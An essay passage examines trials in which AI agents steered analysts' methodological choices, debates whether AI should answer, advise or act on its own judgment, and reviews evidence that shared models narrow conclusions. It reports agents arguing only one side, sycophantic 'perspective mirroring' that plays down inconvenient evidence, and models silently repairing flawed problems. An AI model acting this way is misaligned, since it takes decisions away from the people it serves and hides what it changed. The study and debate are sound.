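Zhang and Coston found that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the measure of productivity, the figure was 92%. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

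The agent was also assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller direct effect. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favored it, and chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.069). The four earlier coin flips mattered more. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, those flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. 新智元 explains that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, when the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. An agent could therefore largely determine the conclusion without arguing for it.

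Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Experts behave similarly without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which real estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while the real estate agents mostly denied it.

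### How much to make of the 86%

Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, because both options were defensible. Someone with no preference loses little by accepting a colleague's suggestion, and many of the analysts probably had no preference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The agent stated its view first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The 60% who switched are harder to explain this way. Some of them may have changed their minds because the argument was good, but the trial can't distinguish them from those who went along without being persuaded.

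The trial used one task with made-up data, and nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might argue less firmly.

The agent seems to have helped the analysts with the rest of the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with only 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, so the comparison is rough. If it holds up, the agent helped the analysts answer the question better but also made them less independent in choosing it.

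Expertise may protect people more when they divide up the work themselves. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who did a data science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. This may be because checking an agent's work catches errors, and choosing yield per hectare isn't an error.

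The statistical weighting in the trial helped determine whether farmers kept a service, though it looks like part of how the work is done. This complicates a common division of work, which Anthropic finds in its data on Claude Code, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It found that they kept high-level thinking and decisions requiring "taste" for themselves, though they expected to hand over more as models improved.

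### Should the AI answer, advise or act?

Suppose Asha asks an AI system for a plan to cut average bus journey times in Eastmere, and the system has data suggesting that Carol's question matters more. It could do what she asked, do that and also point out Carol's question, or write a plan for evening buses instead.

People who favor answering the question as asked can point out that voters elected Asha and can remove her, but can do neither with the AI. She may also know things it doesn't, for instance that the council debated evening buses last month and rejected them. A tool that does what people ask is predictable, so they can plan around its limits. The coin-flip trial strengthens this case. If experts adopt an agent's preference 86% of the time, people will usually accept a model's "better" question, so keeping to the question Asha asked is the surest way to keep the decision with her.

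However, answering without comment also influences people. A polished plan with maps and costs makes the original question look more settled than it was. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes "perspective mirroring", in which a system adopts the user's way of seeing things and plays down inconvenient evidence. It cites a study of 38 people's interactions with AI over two weeks, in which models often agreed with users more when they had information about them. For three of the five models, a condensed profile of the user increased agreement most. So an assistant that knows Asha well might be the least likely to mention Carol's question.

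The case for advising is that Asha gets the information and keeps the choice. It also takes little of her time. If a note takes two minutes to read and could save her eight hours of work on the wrong question, it is worth reading as long as it has more than a 2 / 480, or about 0.4%, chance of doing so. But this holds only if she reads the notes, and someone who gets one with every request will soon stop. How the model writes the note also matters. In the trial, the agent influenced people without deceiving them. According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, it did so by "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

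They suggest that agents should give the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Turner thinks a standing instruction file could make an agent point out each judgment call and say why the analyst might decide differently. These measures are plausible, but the trial didn't test them. KIberblick also suggests writing down one's own inclination before prompting the agent, which requires no change to the software.

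One argument for acting without asking first is that people usually want a result rather than compliance with their wording. If a client's planned extension would block the only fire exit, a good architect moves the extension. Asking first also isn't always possible, because an agent may work overnight while its user sleeps. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. An agent that stopped at every doubtful choice would be much less useful.

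But an agent that acts on its own question can be wrong about what the person wants, and she may not find out. The models that silently repaired flawed engineering problems show how easily this happens. Acting is therefore easiest to defend when the facts settle which question is better, the person can undo the result, and the agent tells her what it changed. If the furniture shop has closed for good, Petra's assistant can give her directions to the nearest open branch and explain why. This reasoning doesn't justify giving Asha a plan for evening buses, because she could know everything in the table and still prefer her own question.

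So the right response depends on whether people disagree about facts or about values, and the model has to identify which. For example, a manager may want to give KWBench's difficult engineer a real chance, and the model can mistakenly respond as if she had missed the legal risk. When the model can't tell which kind of disagreement it is, advising is the safer choice, because it does little harm if the facts turn out to be decisive.

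OpenAI gave its answer in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), a revision of its public description of how its models should behave. It makes faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as normally the best evidence of those values. This is close to advising, with some room to act when other evidence of a person's aims is strong. It helps more in Petra's case, where the aim is clear, than in Eastmere, where the council as a whole hasn't decided what it values and Asha can speak only for herself.

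The people a question affects are often not in the conversation. Carol's potential passengers won't see Asha's prompt. A model can't represent them, but it can point out that the requested measure leaves them out. Asha can then decide whether to ask them.

### When many people ask the same few models

An analyst who adopts an agent's preference affects only one report, but if thousands of analysts use the same model, their reports may agree only because they adopted the same preference. When the researchers gave the agent no preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Coin flips would produce any particular set of five in 3% of runs, or one in 32.

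Suppose every analyst's agent leaned the same way, and each analyst followed it on 86% of decisions, independently each time. About 55% of analysts (0.86⁴) would then follow the agent on all four analytical choices, compared with 6% if they chose at random. A minister who saw most of a dozen teams reach the same conclusion might take it as strong confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

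However, the same model can make different choices from one run to the next. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses to test. The agents differed substantially in which measures they chose, much as human researchers do. The agents in the farming task may have been much more uniform because they had only two options per decision, while the market data allowed many. We can't tell which pattern a new question will produce without running the model several times.

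*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that using language-model agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Its tasks included predicting which of two Facebook pages a person would rather follow.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of whether AI narrows the questions scientists ask. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

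The reduction in topics is small, and the study is observational, so AI users may differ from other scientists in ways that explain part of it. Because the papers span decades, the result mostly concerns AI used to analyze data, not chatbots that suggest what to study. Hao and colleagues think the tools draw researchers toward subjects with plentiful data. Fujimura's agents also favored such subjects, although their instructions encouraged it. If Hao and colleagues are right, AI can narrow a field's questions without proposing any, because scientists will choose the questions it can help them answer. Models that also propose questions could add to this effect, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

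Using several models may preserve some variety. Mishra and colleagues compared the distributions of people's and models' ratings of how interesting math problems are. They measured how far the ratings would have to move, on average, on a 100-point scale to turn one distribution into the other. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. GPT-5's ratings were 21.2 points from people's, and the closest single model's were 12.4 points away. Combined ratings from small groups of models came within about 9.1 points on problems the researchers had not used to pick the groups. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family resemble one another.

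Models that match the spread of human ratings may still fail to produce questions that people would miss. Even so, Eastmere's council could cheaply ask three unrelated models and a few residents of the outlying estates to state the problem separately before anyone drafts a plan.
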